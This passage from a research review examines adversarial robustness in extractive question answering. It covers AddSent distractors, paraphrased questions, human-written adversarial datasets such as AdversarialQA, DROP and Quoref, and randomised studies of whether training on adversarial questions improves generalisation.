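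Part of that fall may come from fine-tuning on the hard examples alone, as Liu and colleagues did. Jia and Liang, like Wang and Bansal, mixed theirs with ordinary passages and lost about a point or less. When AddSentDiverse examples are mixed into the training data, the result looks much more like Outcome 1, which would place the fault mainly in SQuAD's training data. This fits Jia's later view that SQuAD never required a model to decide whether a sentence answers the question. The comparison is loose, because Wang and Bansal used far more than a few hundred distractors.

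Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested the suspicion about position. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-small on 700 AddOneSent examples, which raised its exact-match score on AddOneSent from 63.6 to 74.6. When they shuffled the sentences of each passage, the gain shrank from 11.0 points to 5.4. Scores fell by about two points on ordinary SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions from other sources.

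About half of the improvement therefore depended on the distractor being at the end. The other half may not reflect better reading either. Chen and Tanrikulu describe no separate test set, and the shuffled passages keep the same questions and answers, so the model may have remembered some of them. Their own variant, which picks the 500 examples on which the model's score varied most during training, did slightly better (76.9, and 68.2 with shuffled sentences) but has the same problem.

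### What pretraining achieved without any distractors

A model that has never trained on distractors can't have learned their position or their fake answers, so gains from pretraining on plain text are easier to interpret than gains from retraining on distractors. In *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2022) tested two sizes of BERT without training them on distractors. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) gives scores for RoBERTa.

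| F1 | Original passages | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| BERT-base | 87.3 | 52.9 | 63.4 |
| BERT-large | 93.3 | 67.8 | 76.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.6 | 72.3 | 79.3 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

RoBERTa's score on original passages comes from its own paper and covers the whole development set. Results vary somewhat between laboratories. For BERT-base under AddSent, *QAInfomax* (2019) reports 51.0 and *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* reports 54.0. But the order of the models is clear, and RoBERTa-large scored higher on AddSent than the BiDAF model trained on AddSent's own distractors.

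RoBERTa-large scored two points above people on ordinary passages but ten points below them under AddOneSent. Pretraining had greatly reduced the weakness without removing it. Exact-match scores show the same pattern. Aspillaga and colleagues found that AddSent lowered RoBERTa's score from 85.8 to 61.5 and XLNet's from 85.2 to 61.6, while the older Match-LSTM fell from 60.8 to 24.8.

Strings of unrelated words had mostly stopped working. RoBERTa still scored 84.3 with AddCommon strings made for the 2017 models and 77.3 with AddAny strings. Aspillaga and colleagues didn't search for new strings against RoBERTa, so other strings might still have worked.

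### Rewording the question

Rewording a question without changing its meaning tests for oversensitivity, whereas distractors mainly test for overstability. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, trained a network to paraphrase SQuAD questions and kept 1,062 paraphrases that two crowdworkers both judged equivalent to the original. A model correctly answered "flattened" when asked what "was happening to" subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe, but answered "growth" when asked what "was going on with" them.

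Such failures were fairly rare. BERT fell from 90.8 to 87.6 F1 on the paraphrases and BiDAF fell from 76.9 to 73.5, so the much stronger model lost almost as much as the weaker one. Xu and colleagues ran the same BERT models on these paraphrases and on AddSent:

| F1 points lost | Paraphrased questions | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.7 | 34.4 |
| BERT-large | 2.3 | 25.5 |

Distractors lowered the larger model's score by nine points less than the smaller model's, but rewording the questions lowered it by only 0.4 points less. A score on one test is therefore a poor guide to the score on the other. Learning to skip the last sentence also wouldn't help a model with reworded questions, because the passage is unchanged.

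Gan and Ng also wrote 56 paraphrased questions by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage. One passage about the television series Doctor Who says that its episodes "have been televised since 1963" and that filming for high-definition television (HDTV) began with a 2009 special. A model answered 2009 when asked in what year Doctor Who began being shown in HDTV, but 1963 when asked "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?" On these paraphrased questions, BERT's score fell from 89.3 to 63.2 and BiDAF's from 81.6 to 38.3.

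These are rewordings too, but they exploit the same word matching as AddSent and cause losses of a similar size. Wording that points to the wrong sentence seems to hurt a model most, whether the change is in the passage or in the question.

Retraining also helped here. Gan and Ng added 25,000 automatically generated paraphrases to the training data, again using words that appear near wrong answers. BERT then got 39 of the 56 questions exactly right, up from 32, while its F1 on ordinary questions fell by only half a point. But a gain of seven questions is weak evidence, and the automatic paraphrases imitate the way Gan and Ng wrote the test.

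### The 2026 ELECTRA result

*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, a university course project by Choudhury and Rajasingh, seems to show that this training removes the weakness almost completely. They trained ELECTRA-base (110 million parameters) on a mixture of roughly 80% ordinary SQuAD examples and 20% AddSent examples. Its exact-match score on AddSent rose from 68.90 to 88.43. A version also trained to prefer the right name or date over others of the same type in the passage reached 89.89.

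Surprisingly, the first version's score on ordinary SQuAD also rose, from 85.46 to 89.97. In the earlier retraining experiments with distractors, that score had always fallen at least slightly. ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million parameters, dropped from 78.16 to 62.85 on SQuAD after training on a similar mixture, and Choudhury and Rajasingh concluded that the smaller model lacked the capacity to learn both tasks.

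The improvement may instead come from near-identical examples appearing in both the training and test data. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'*, the released AddSent file has no training portion. All 3,560 rows come from SQuAD's development questions, and many differ only in the distracting sentence. Choudhury and Rajasingh trained on 1,779 AddSent examples, almost exactly half of the file, and don't describe how they split it.

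If they divided the rows at random, most test questions would also have been in the training data, and the model could answer them from memory. If a question has four rows and one is in the test half, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training half is about 1 − 0.5³, or seven in eight. Liu and colleagues avoided this overlap by taking their fine-tuning examples from a separate training split.

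The scores before and after training may not cover the same questions. The score after training, 88.43%, corresponds to 1,574 correct answers out of 1,780, which is half of the file. No whole number of correct answers out of 1,780 gives the score before training, 68.90%, but 2,453 out of 3,560 does. The model was therefore probably tested on every row before training and on half of them afterwards.

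Leaked AddSent questions can't account for all of the reported 4.5-point rise on SQuAD. They make up at most 1,000 of the 10,570 development questions, or 9.5%. The untreated model got 14.5% of the development set wrong, so if its error rate on the leaked questions was typical, correcting all those errors would add about 1.4 points (0.095 × 14.5).

The rest may come from a second leak. Choudhury and Rajasingh list 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples in their training mixture, which is exactly the size of the development set. If these were the development questions, the model was trained on the same SQuAD questions used to test it. The match is suspicious but not conclusive, because they also give 10,570 as the size of the whole mixture, and a model trained on the test questions shouldn't have dropped 15 points on them, as ELECTRA-small did, unless its training was too short for it to memorise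 much.

Separating the training and test data by article would still leave the problem that AddSentMod exposed in 2017. The AddSent examples in both sets have their distractors in the same place and draw fake answers from the same short list. Under those conditions BiDAF scored 70.4 F1 and Wang and Bansal's model scored 79.55, but both lost more than 30 points on AddSentMod. Choudhury and Rajasingh didn't move the distractors or change the fake answers. Their comparison of model sizes doesn't rule out the problem either, because a larger model is usually also better at memorising answers and picking up cues. Finding out how much of the 88.43 reflects better reading would require both a split by article and a test of the trained model on AddSentMod.

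## AdversarialQA: people write questions that a model gets wrong

AddSent makes all its distractors from the same word swaps and grammar rules, so a model can learn to recognise them without getting better at reading. From 2018, researchers increasingly asked people to write the hard examples instead. A person can use any trick the language allows, and can usually tell whether a question still has a right answer. Programs that generate examples struggled especially with longer texts. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) found that a paraphrasing network produced valid paraphrases of paragraph-long quiz questions only 3% of the time.

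### From unanswerable questions to repeated rounds

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, wanted models to decide whether a passage answers the question, which the original SQuAD never required. They paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, and added them to the original questions to make SQuAD 2.0. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty. A system should decline to answer, but the act is a plausible wrong answer.

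The best model they tested scored 66.3 F1, compared with 89.5 for people. A model that declined every question would have scored 48.9. They also made unanswerable questions automatically, using the word swaps that Jia and Liang had used for AddSent. The same model scored 89.6 when trained and tested with the automatic questions, and 67.6 when trained and tested with the human ones. The human questions were more varied. In a sample of 100 human questions, 41 relied on an antonym or a swapped name, number or date, as the automatic ones did, and 52 used something else, such as a negation or a condition that nothing in the paragraph meets. The other seven were answerable.

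Unlike these workers, Wallace and colleagues' writers had a model to try their questions on. They wrote for Quizbowl, a quiz for school and university teams in which each question starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones, and players can interrupt as soon as they know the answer. While a writer typed, the screen showed the system's top five guesses and highlighted the words that led to them. One writer began a question about Brahms by mentioning Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the system got it right because Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article. When the writer replaced the name with a description of Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, the system guessed Chopin.

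115 people wrote 1,213 questions this way. To check whether the questions were also harder for humans, Wallace and colleagues read 60 of them to experienced players, mixed with 60 ordinary championship questions. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, and they interrupted earlier on the new ones. Machines did much worse on the new questions. A system that had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions lost 300–30 to a comparable team on the new ones.

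The effect on other systems depended on which system the question writers targeted, though. Questions written against a search-based system also lowered the accuracy of neural networks, including one that no question writer had targeted, which fell from 54.1% to 32.4%. Questions written against a neural network hardly affected the search-based system.

Quizbowl authors could give up and submit a question that the system answered correctly. In *DROP*, by Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), crowdworkers could submit only questions that BiDAF, running in the background as they wrote, got wrong. The resulting dataset has 96,567 questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The best existing system scored 32.7 F1 and experts scored 96.4.

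Workers could easily beat BiDAF with such questions. In one passage a painting sells for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference. BiDAF answered "$16.3 million". It can only return words from the passage, so it would have failed however plainly the worker had worded the question.

*Quoref* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used BERT trained on SQuAD as the adversary and kept to answers that appear in the passage. Its questions, about 24,000 in total, are about coreference, where different expressions refer to the same thing. In one film plot, the characters nickname a toucan Amigo, and Liz later hides "him" in her dress. The worker asked for the name of the character in the dress. The best model, XLNet, scored 70.5 F1, and people scored 93.4.

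BERT itself reached 66.4 after training on Quoref, but partly by using a new shortcut. The answer was the first or most frequently mentioned entity in the paragraph for 51% of the questions it got right, compared with 12% of those it got wrong. The adversary had kept out questions that a model could answer with cues from SQuAD, but not those answerable with this cue, which only became useful in the new dataset, where many paragraphs are about one main character. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) later concluded that a high score on Quoref doesn't necessarily show skill at coreference.

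One response to this problem is to train a new model on the collected examples and start again. Nie, Williams and colleagues did this for three rounds in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). The model was given a passage and had to judge whether a statement about it was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This is definitely correct, but the model chose "neither".

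At least two other people had to confirm the right label before such an example could enter the test set. Nie and colleagues then trained a stronger model on the new examples and asked the workers to write examples that this model would get wrong. From the second round, they used several trained copies of the model and picked one at random each turn, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

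In the first round, the model made confirmed errors on 18.3% of all statements. The share fell to 8.1% in the second round. In the third, which added news, fiction and other sources, it was 8.6% overall and 6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone. Nie and colleagues wanted the rounds to continue indefinitely, so that the test would get harder as models improved.

### The AdversarialQA protocol

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) returned to the SQuAD task. They let workers ask anything about a SQuAD passage, as long as the question had only one answer there, and hoped the questions would reveal what SQuAD-trained models still couldn't do. DROP and Quoref, by contrast, had told workers what kind of question to ask, and models' failures on them mostly concern arithmetic or coreference. Bartolo and colleagues expected their method to be most useful on tasks where models already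 outscore people, and described the resulting data as "a magnifying glass on model performance".

They also wanted to know whether questions written against one model would still be useful once a stronger model appeared. So they collected three datasets, D(BiDAF), D(BERT) and D(RoBERTa), with questions written against BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. All three models had been trained on SQuAD, where they scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 F1. Together, the datasets are known as AdversarialQA.

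A worker reads a passage, types a question and highlights the answer. The model then answers the same question, and the software computes the F1 score between the two answers. If the score is above 40, the model wins and the worker has to try again. Otherwise the worker has beaten the model, and the question is then checked.

The threshold allows for small differences in where an answer starts and ends, such as "New York City" for "New York". But if the worker highlights four words and the model returns just one of them, precision is 1 and recall is 1/4, so F1 is (2 × 1/4) / (5/4) = 0.4, or 40 points, and the worker wins. If that one word was a good answer, the model is marked wrong only because its answer was shorter. This may be one reason the average answer grew from 2.6 words in SQuAD to 3.2 in D(RoBERTa). Another is that workers asked more "why" questions, which tend to need longer answers.

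### Workers, checks and cost

Bartolo and colleagues recruited workers in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States who had completed at least 1,000 online tasks, with over 98% of their work approved. Applicants practised highlighting answers and writing questions, then tried a full task against BiDAF. The researchers read the results and accepted 752 of the 1,386 people who finished.

They kept checking after that. For a worker who had completed n tasks, they reviewed

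⌊5 × log₁₀(n) + 1⌋

of them, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is 6 tasks out of 10 but only 11 out of 100, so new workers got the closest attention. If less than 80% of a worker's sample was acceptable, the researchers threw out everything that person had written. They did this to 99 workers.

Each task paid $2 for up to five questions that the model got wrong. A task took 9 minutes on average with BiDAF as the model, 12 with BERT and 11 with RoBERTa. The project cost about $27,000, including training and checking, or 75 cents for each of the 36,000 questions.

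Bartolo and colleagues also had three other workers answer each validation and test question. They kept a question only if at least one of those workers gave the same answer as its writer.

| | D(BiDAF) | D(BERT) | D(RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Validation questions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test questions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
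| Checked questions that proved answerable | 87.95% | 85.41% | 82.63% |
| Human exact match, test set | 62.6 | 63.9 | 58.7 |
| Human F1, test set | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

RoBERTa gave the exact reference answer to 86.9% of ordinary SQuAD questions, yet people with a little training wrote a question it got wrong on 44% of their attempts. Some of those questions were faulty, so multiplying the success rate by the share of questions that proved answerable gives a rough rate of valid successes: 52% against BiDAF, 40% against BERT and 36% against RoBERTa. Even 36% is high for a model that outscored people on SQuAD.

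The training questions didn't get the three-person check, so between one in eight and one in six of them may have an answer that other readers wouldn't give. However, Bartolo and colleagues did remove all the work of anyone who had more than half of their checked questions rejected.

Human scores are harder to interpret. Bartolo and colleagues calculated them by comparing the writer's answer with one picked at random from the three checkers' answers. The F1 scores fall as the adversary gets stronger, and Bartolo and colleagues concluded that the questions were getting harder for people too. More of the questions may also have been badly written, since obscure questions and badly written ones both produce disagreement. They acknowledged that the two are difficult to separate.

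The human scores aren't comparable with the 91.2 F1 that people reached on SQuAD either. AdversarialQA has one reference answer per question where SQuAD has several, which lowers the human score. Filtering raises it, because questions that all three checkers got wrong were removed. If the check required an exact match, counting those questions as errors would lower human exact match on D(RoBERTa) from 58.7 to about 48.5 (58.7 × 0.826). So the 73.7 F1 roughly measures how closely two crowdworkers agree on the questions that were kept, and a careful reader could probably do better.

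### How the questions changed

Workers' questions reused less of the passage's wording. In SQuAD, the longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 words. It averages 2.2 in D(BiDAF), 2.1 in D(BERT) and 2.0 in D(RoBERTa), so most of the drop came with BiDAF, the weakest adversary. The questions stayed at about ten words, but fewer began with "when" or "how", and fewer answers were dates, names or numbers.

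We would expect this if workers had discovered for themselves the rule of thumb that Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe described in 2017, and were writing questions to defeat it. A model that looks for a date near the question's words fails when the answer isn't a date and the passage doesn't contain those words.

To find out what the questions required, Bartolo and colleagues read 100 from each validation set and gave each question up to three of 13 labels. These four examples show some of the types:

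| What the question requires | What the passage says | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an explicit statement | Maududi was an important early twentieth-century figure in India's Islamic revival | Who was an important early figure in the Islamic revival in India? | Maududi |
| Background knowledge | The film's cast included Sting, Sean Bean, Melanie Griffith and Tommy Lee Jones | Which musician was featured in the film Stormy Monday? | Sting |
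| Several steps | Tamara de Lempicka married Tadeusz Lempicki; she represented the Art Deco style | Into what family did the artist who represented the Art Deco style marry? | Lempicki |
| Comparison | Bert Bolin became chair in 1988 and Robert Watson in 1997 | Who was elected earlier, Robert Watson or Bert Bolin? | Bert Bolin |

The passage states the answer almost word for word for 57% of the questions in SQuAD, but only 8% in D(BiDAF). All three new datasets had more paraphrasing than SQuAD, and background knowledge and multi-step inference became more common as the adversary got stronger. A few of their questions also required reasoning about time or space, which SQuAD questions rarely do.

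Comparisons, by contrast, were most common in D(BiDAF), where they made up 11% of the sample, against 1% in D(BERT) and 3% in D(RoBERTa). Bartolo and colleagues suggested that BiDAF was worse at comparing things. They had trained each model on 10,000 SQuAD questions and tested it on a part of DROP, where comparisons are common. BiDAF scored 8.6 F1, BERT 28.9 and RoBERTa 39.4. But BERT's score is also poor, so comparisons should have fooled it too. Workers may have found other tactics first.

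Harder questions are not necessarily more like the ones people really ask. Bartolo and colleagues labelled 100 questions from NaturalQuestions, a dataset of queries people typed into Google, and found that 42% had an explicitly stated answer. In this respect, real queries are much closer to the questions in SQuAD than to those in D(BiDAF).

### One question from each dataset

NLP-progress' *Question answering*, an online guide to datasets, gives an example question from each part of AdversarialQA. In the D(BiDAF) example, the passage is about Martin Luther's marriage to Katharina von Bora, and it includes Luther's words to Wenceslaus Link that "the Lord has plunged me into marriage". The question is "In a letter who did Luther credit for his union with Katharina?", and the answer is "the Lord". The words "letter", "credit" and "union" don't occur in the passage, so a reader has to infer that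 Luther wrote to Link in a letter and that "union" means the marriage. A system that looks for a person near the matching words would find several candidates that seem more likely than "the Lord", including Link.

The D(BERT) question is "What are in the orbitals of atoms?" Its passage explains why oxygen reacts slowly with most organic molecules, and repeatedly mentions electrons and orbitals without explaining that the electrons are in the orbitals. Someone who has studied chemistry can answer "electrons" without the passage, but other readers must infer it from a difficult paragraph. BERT's failure might reflect a lack of chemistry knowledge more than poor reading.

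The D(RoBERTa) example uses a passage about deforestation in the Amazon, which describes Brazil as the second-largest producer of soybeans after the United States. The worker asked which "of the two countries that produce soybeans" is cutting down rain forest to produce more. A reader has to find both countries in one sentence and connect Brazil with the logging described elsewhere. The answer, Brazil, is easy enough to reach by elimination, but the question is careless because other countries also grow soybeans and, according to the passage, most of the cleared land became cattle pasture.

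Other examples that Bartolo and colleagues chose to publish are equally mixed. One passage lists a university's well-known graduates, among them the chess grandmaster Samuel Reshevsky, and the D(RoBERTa) question is "Who thinks three moves ahead?" This is a good test of whether a model can use background knowledge of chess to interpret a description. A D(BERT) question asks where "almost half the people" died. In the passage, about 7,000 of Newcastle's 20,000 inhabitants died of plague, which is 35%. A sensible reader would find the answer to both questions, but a model could easily fail the second because the worker worded it imprecisely.

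### What the work was like in 2022

Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) described the task from the question writer's side in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. They took part in a competition to write 100 questions meant to fool one of the strongest question-answering models of the time. The competition used Dynabench, an online platform with the same 40% threshold. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language technology.

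The platform counted 45 of the three writers' questions as fooling the model, excluding two that it counted only because the writers had highlighted the wrong answer. A writer working alone needed about 25 minutes for each success. Sessions with two people took 46 minutes of combined working time per success, and sessions with three took 73. In 2020, a crowdworker who produced three to five successful questions in an average task against RoBERTa needed only two to four minutes for each. The comparison is rough because the 2022 model was stronger and the competition also required a written explanation of every success, but the work had clearly become slower. The writers found it tiring, and in the longer group sessions they sometimes submitted a question just to move on.

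The model was good at questions about names and dates, even when the paragraph contained several other names that could have distracted it. The writers beat the model more often with questions that asked for both "what" and "why", or that needed information from separate parts of the passage. They also did better on subjects they knew. All four of their science questions succeeded, compared with 8 of 23 on sport.

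In ten further cases the platform marked a wrong answer from the model as right. Asked what the film producer Eric Fellner was working on, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The scoring ignores "a", so the reference has six words, and the model's answer contains four of them and no others. Precision is therefore 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 80, the same as for "New York City". AdversarialQA used the same rule, so its workers probably lost some questions of this kind too. The dataset would then contain too few questions on which a model finds the right place in the passage but leaves out a word that matters.

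Romero Diaz and colleagues exploited the model's preference for short answers. When they asked for the "full location" of a television plot, it answered "South Pacific Ocean" instead of "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean". They also recommended phrasing a question as a five-year-old might. They said that many of the questions that fooled the model were unnatural and probably not much use in real applications, and suggested that platforms for collecting such questions should also score how natural they sound.

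## Whether training on adversarial questions improves generalisation

Besides test questions, workers hired by Bartolo and colleagues wrote 30,000 training questions that BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa answered incorrectly. These questions are an unusual sample, so a model trained on them might improve only on adversarial tests.

### What models learned from 10,000 questions

Bartolo and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 questions from one part of AdversarialQA at a time. For comparison, they trained it on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages, so neither the amount of data nor the choice of passages can explain a difference. They tested the models on all three parts, on SQuAD, and on the questions in NaturalQuestions and DROP whose answer is a single span. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores, averaged over ten training runs:

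| Training questions | SQuAD | D(BiDAF) | D(BERT) | D(RoBERTa) | NaturalQuestions | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
| D(BiDAF) | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| D(BERT) | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
| D(RoBERTa) | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

(The SQuAD scores are lower than usual because Bartolo and colleagues kept only one reference answer per question.)

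RoBERTa clearly learned something from the adversarial questions. It scored 22.1 on D(RoBERTa) after training on 10,000 ordinary questions, and 26.7 after training on the whole SQuAD training set of 87,599 questions. After training on 10,000 questions from D(RoBERTa), it scored 41.0.

The choice of adversary made little difference to this gain. RoBERTa scored 39.9 after training on D(BiDAF), whose writers only had to beat a model from 2016. That is 1.1 points lower than after training on D(RoBERTa), a gap within the normal variation between training runs. BERT did slightly better on D(RoBERTa) after training on D(BiDAF) (42.5) than after training on D(RoBERTa) (41.2). Questions written against a weak model therefore remain useful as training data once a stronger model appears.

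Scores on SQuAD fell as the adversary got stronger, from 80.0 after training on D(BiDAF) to 72.1 after training on D(RoBERTa). Bartolo and colleagues suggested that the questions had become less like SQuAD's, or that BERT and RoBERTa are limited in what they can learn from questions designed to beat them. Faulty questions may also contribute, since they were more common with the stronger adversaries. Scores on NaturalQuestions fell in the same order, so SQuAD's conventions don't fully explain the loss.

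NaturalQuestions is the better test of ordinary reading here, since none of the training questions came from it. Compared with training on SQuAD, training on D(BiDAF) raised scores by 4.1 points for RoBERTa and 1.6 for BERT, while training on D(RoBERTa) lowered them by 1.2 points for RoBERTa and 5.8 for BERT.

The largest gain outside AdversarialQA was on DROP, where D(BiDAF) raised RoBERTa's score by 16 points. Bartolo and colleagues linked the advantage of D(BiDAF) over the other two parts to comparisons, which make up 60% of a sample from DROP and are more common in D(BiDAF). This can explain only a small part of the gain, because D(BERT) contains almost no comparisons and still raised the score by 13.2 points. A more likely reason for most of the gain is that DROP's workers also had to beat a model, BiDAF, and so learned to avoid questions that word matching can answer.

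BiDAF learned almost nothing from the adversarial questions. After training on D(BiDAF), it scored 11.6 on new questions from D(BiDAF), less than after training on SQuAD (15.7), and its SQuAD score dropped from 54.3 to 20.9. BERT and RoBERTa are pretrained on large amounts of text, but BiDAF has to learn most of the task from the 10,000 examples, and hard questions seem to be poor training data for a model without that pretraining.

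In practice nobody has to choose between the two kinds of question. When Bartolo and colleagues added adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set, RoBERTa's losses on SQuAD disappeared:

| Training questions | SQuAD | D(BiDAF) | D(BERT) | D(RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| SQuAD and D(BiDAF) | 86.7 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 |
| SQuAD and D(BERT) | 86.7 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 43.7 |
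| SQuAD and D(RoBERTa) | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD and all three | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

D(RoBERTa) was now the most useful addition on all three adversarial tests. Bartolo and colleagues thought that RoBERTa had overfitted to the peculiarities of D(RoBERTa) when it trained on nothing else, and that adding ordinary questions prevented this. With all the data, RoBERTa came within about four points of people on D(BiDAF), the easiest part. On D(RoBERTa), the hardest, the extra examples closed only half the gap and left RoBERTa 21 points behind.

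### A randomised experiment

Different people wrote the SQuAD and AdversarialQA questions, four years apart and under different instructions, so differences between the training sets might come from the workers as well as from the adversary. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed this doubt by assigning workers at random to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. Of the 984 people who took part, 741 wrote questions.

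All three groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions on every passage they saw. The base pay was 75 cents per passage. The two adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong, by the same 40-point F1 threshold as in AdversarialQA, so a worker could double the base pay for a passage. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

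Kaushik and colleagues then matched the training sets passage by passage. If, for example, two of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, those two went into a "fooled" set. Two questions drawn at random from the same five, whether or not they had fooled BERT, went into a "random" set, and two of the five questions that the third group had written on the passage went into a standard set. Each set had about 11,300 training questions for the BERT comparison and 14,600 for the ELECTRA comparison.

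Training on adversarial questions considerably improved RoBERTa's results on AdversarialQA. After training on the questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa got 21.9% of D(RoBERTa) exactly right, compared with 12.8% after training on the standard set. The figures were 30.2% and 20.0% on D(BERT), and 46.3% and 40.0% on D(BiDAF). BERT gained only 1.9 points on D(RoBERTa) and 0.6 on D(BERT), and lost 5.0 on D(BiDAF). Even on adversarial tests, then, whether adversarial training helps depends on the model.

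A broader test used MRQA, a collection of twelve question-answering datasets from a 2019 competition. It includes SQuAD, NaturalQuestions, DROP, biomedical questions (BioASQ), school exams (RACE) and trivia. BERT did worse on all twelve when trained on the fooled set than when trained on the standard set. On BioASQ, for example, its exact-match score was 23.5 instead of 35.1.

BERT's scores after training on the fooled set varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points on BioASQ, so a few bad runs may account for some of the loss. RoBERTa gives steadier evidence. Its standard deviation on BioASQ was 1.3 points, and it did worse on eleven of the twelve datasets. These are the average exact-match scores over all twelve:

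| Training questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions only (23,100) | 20.2 | 46.6 |
| Fooled set | 23.4 | 38.0 |
| Random set | 30.2 | 42.6 |
| Standard set | 33.2 | 43.9 |
| NaturalQuestions and fooled set | 29.3 | 42.2 |
| NaturalQuestions and random set | 33.6 | 47.0 |
| NaturalQuestions and standard set | 35.4 | 47.7 |

Adding the standard set to 23,100 questions from NaturalQuestions raised RoBERTa's average by about a point, but adding the fooled set lowered it by more than four. When BERT was the adversary, RoBERTa averaged six points lower after training with the fooled set than with the standard set, but the gap was only about two points when ELECTRA was the adversary.

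### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

The random set separates two possible effects that adversarial collection usually combines. Workers trying to fool a model may ask different questions from workers who aren't, and researchers then keep only the questions that succeed. The random set should differ from the standard set if trying to fool the model changes the questions, and from the fooled set if the selection matters.

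On the D(RoBERTa) part of AdversarialQA, RoBERTa gained nearly as much from the random set as from the fooled set (21.3 against 21.9), and on the other two parts it gained slightly more from the random set. On all twelve MRQA datasets, both BERT and RoBERTa did better with the random set. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Discarding the questions that failed to fool the model brought no clear benefit on AdversarialQA and accounted for most of the loss in performance on MRQA.

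The two training sets overlap. The fooled set has 3.3 questions per passage and workers wrote five, so about two-thirds of the questions on these passages had fooled BERT, as had roughly two-thirds of those in the random draw. Keeping only questions that fooled BERT therefore probably does more harm than the gap between the two sets indicates.

Part of that damage may come from faulty questions. A worker who highlights the wrong answer fools the model whenever the model is right, so selecting for failures also selects for such mistakes. Selection also changes the mix of questions. Of the 1,130 questions in each BERT validation set, 148 began with "when" in the standard set, 103 in the random set and 50 in the fooled set, while the number beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 182 to 159. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so workers would have had a reason to avoid asking about them,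 and selection would have removed many of the questions they still wrote. A model trained on the remaining questions gets less practice with two of the most common kinds.

To limit this narrowing, Kaushik and colleagues suggested giving workers existing questions to edit, instead of asking them to invent new ones.

### The exception of DROP

RoBERTa's exact-match score on DROP was 24.4 after training on the standard set, 34.1 after the fooled set and 38.1 after the random set. On this one dataset, the randomised experiment agrees with the 16-point gain that Bartolo and colleagues found. DROP is the only one of the twelve MRQA datasets that Kaushik and colleagues single out as adversarially constructed, so it is closer to AdversarialQA than to the other eleven.

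Workers who were trying to fool BERT also wrote more questions about numbers, which should help with DROP's arithmetic. In samples of 100, 18 questions from the random set required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 from the standard set. But practice with numbers can't be the only reason for the gain on DROP, because the random set written against ELECTRA raised RoBERTa's score from 27.5 to 34.1, even though the questions written against ELECTRA contained no more numerical reasoning than their standard set did. BERT gained nothing on DROP from either set written against it.

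### How far the two studies disagree

Bartolo and colleagues reported "strong generalisation" from adversarial questions to ordinary ones, whereas Kaushik and colleagues reported that training on adversarial questions usually makes generalisation worse. Their figures are more similar than their conclusions. On SQuAD, RoBERTa lost 7.7 F1 points when Bartolo and colleagues replaced ordinary training questions with D(BERT), and 4.6 points when Kaushik and colleagues replaced theirs with questions that had fooled BERT. The conclusions differ because Bartolo and colleagues were impressed that a model trained only on hard questions could still answer easy ones so well, while Kaushik and colleagues asked whether training on ordinary questions would have worked better.

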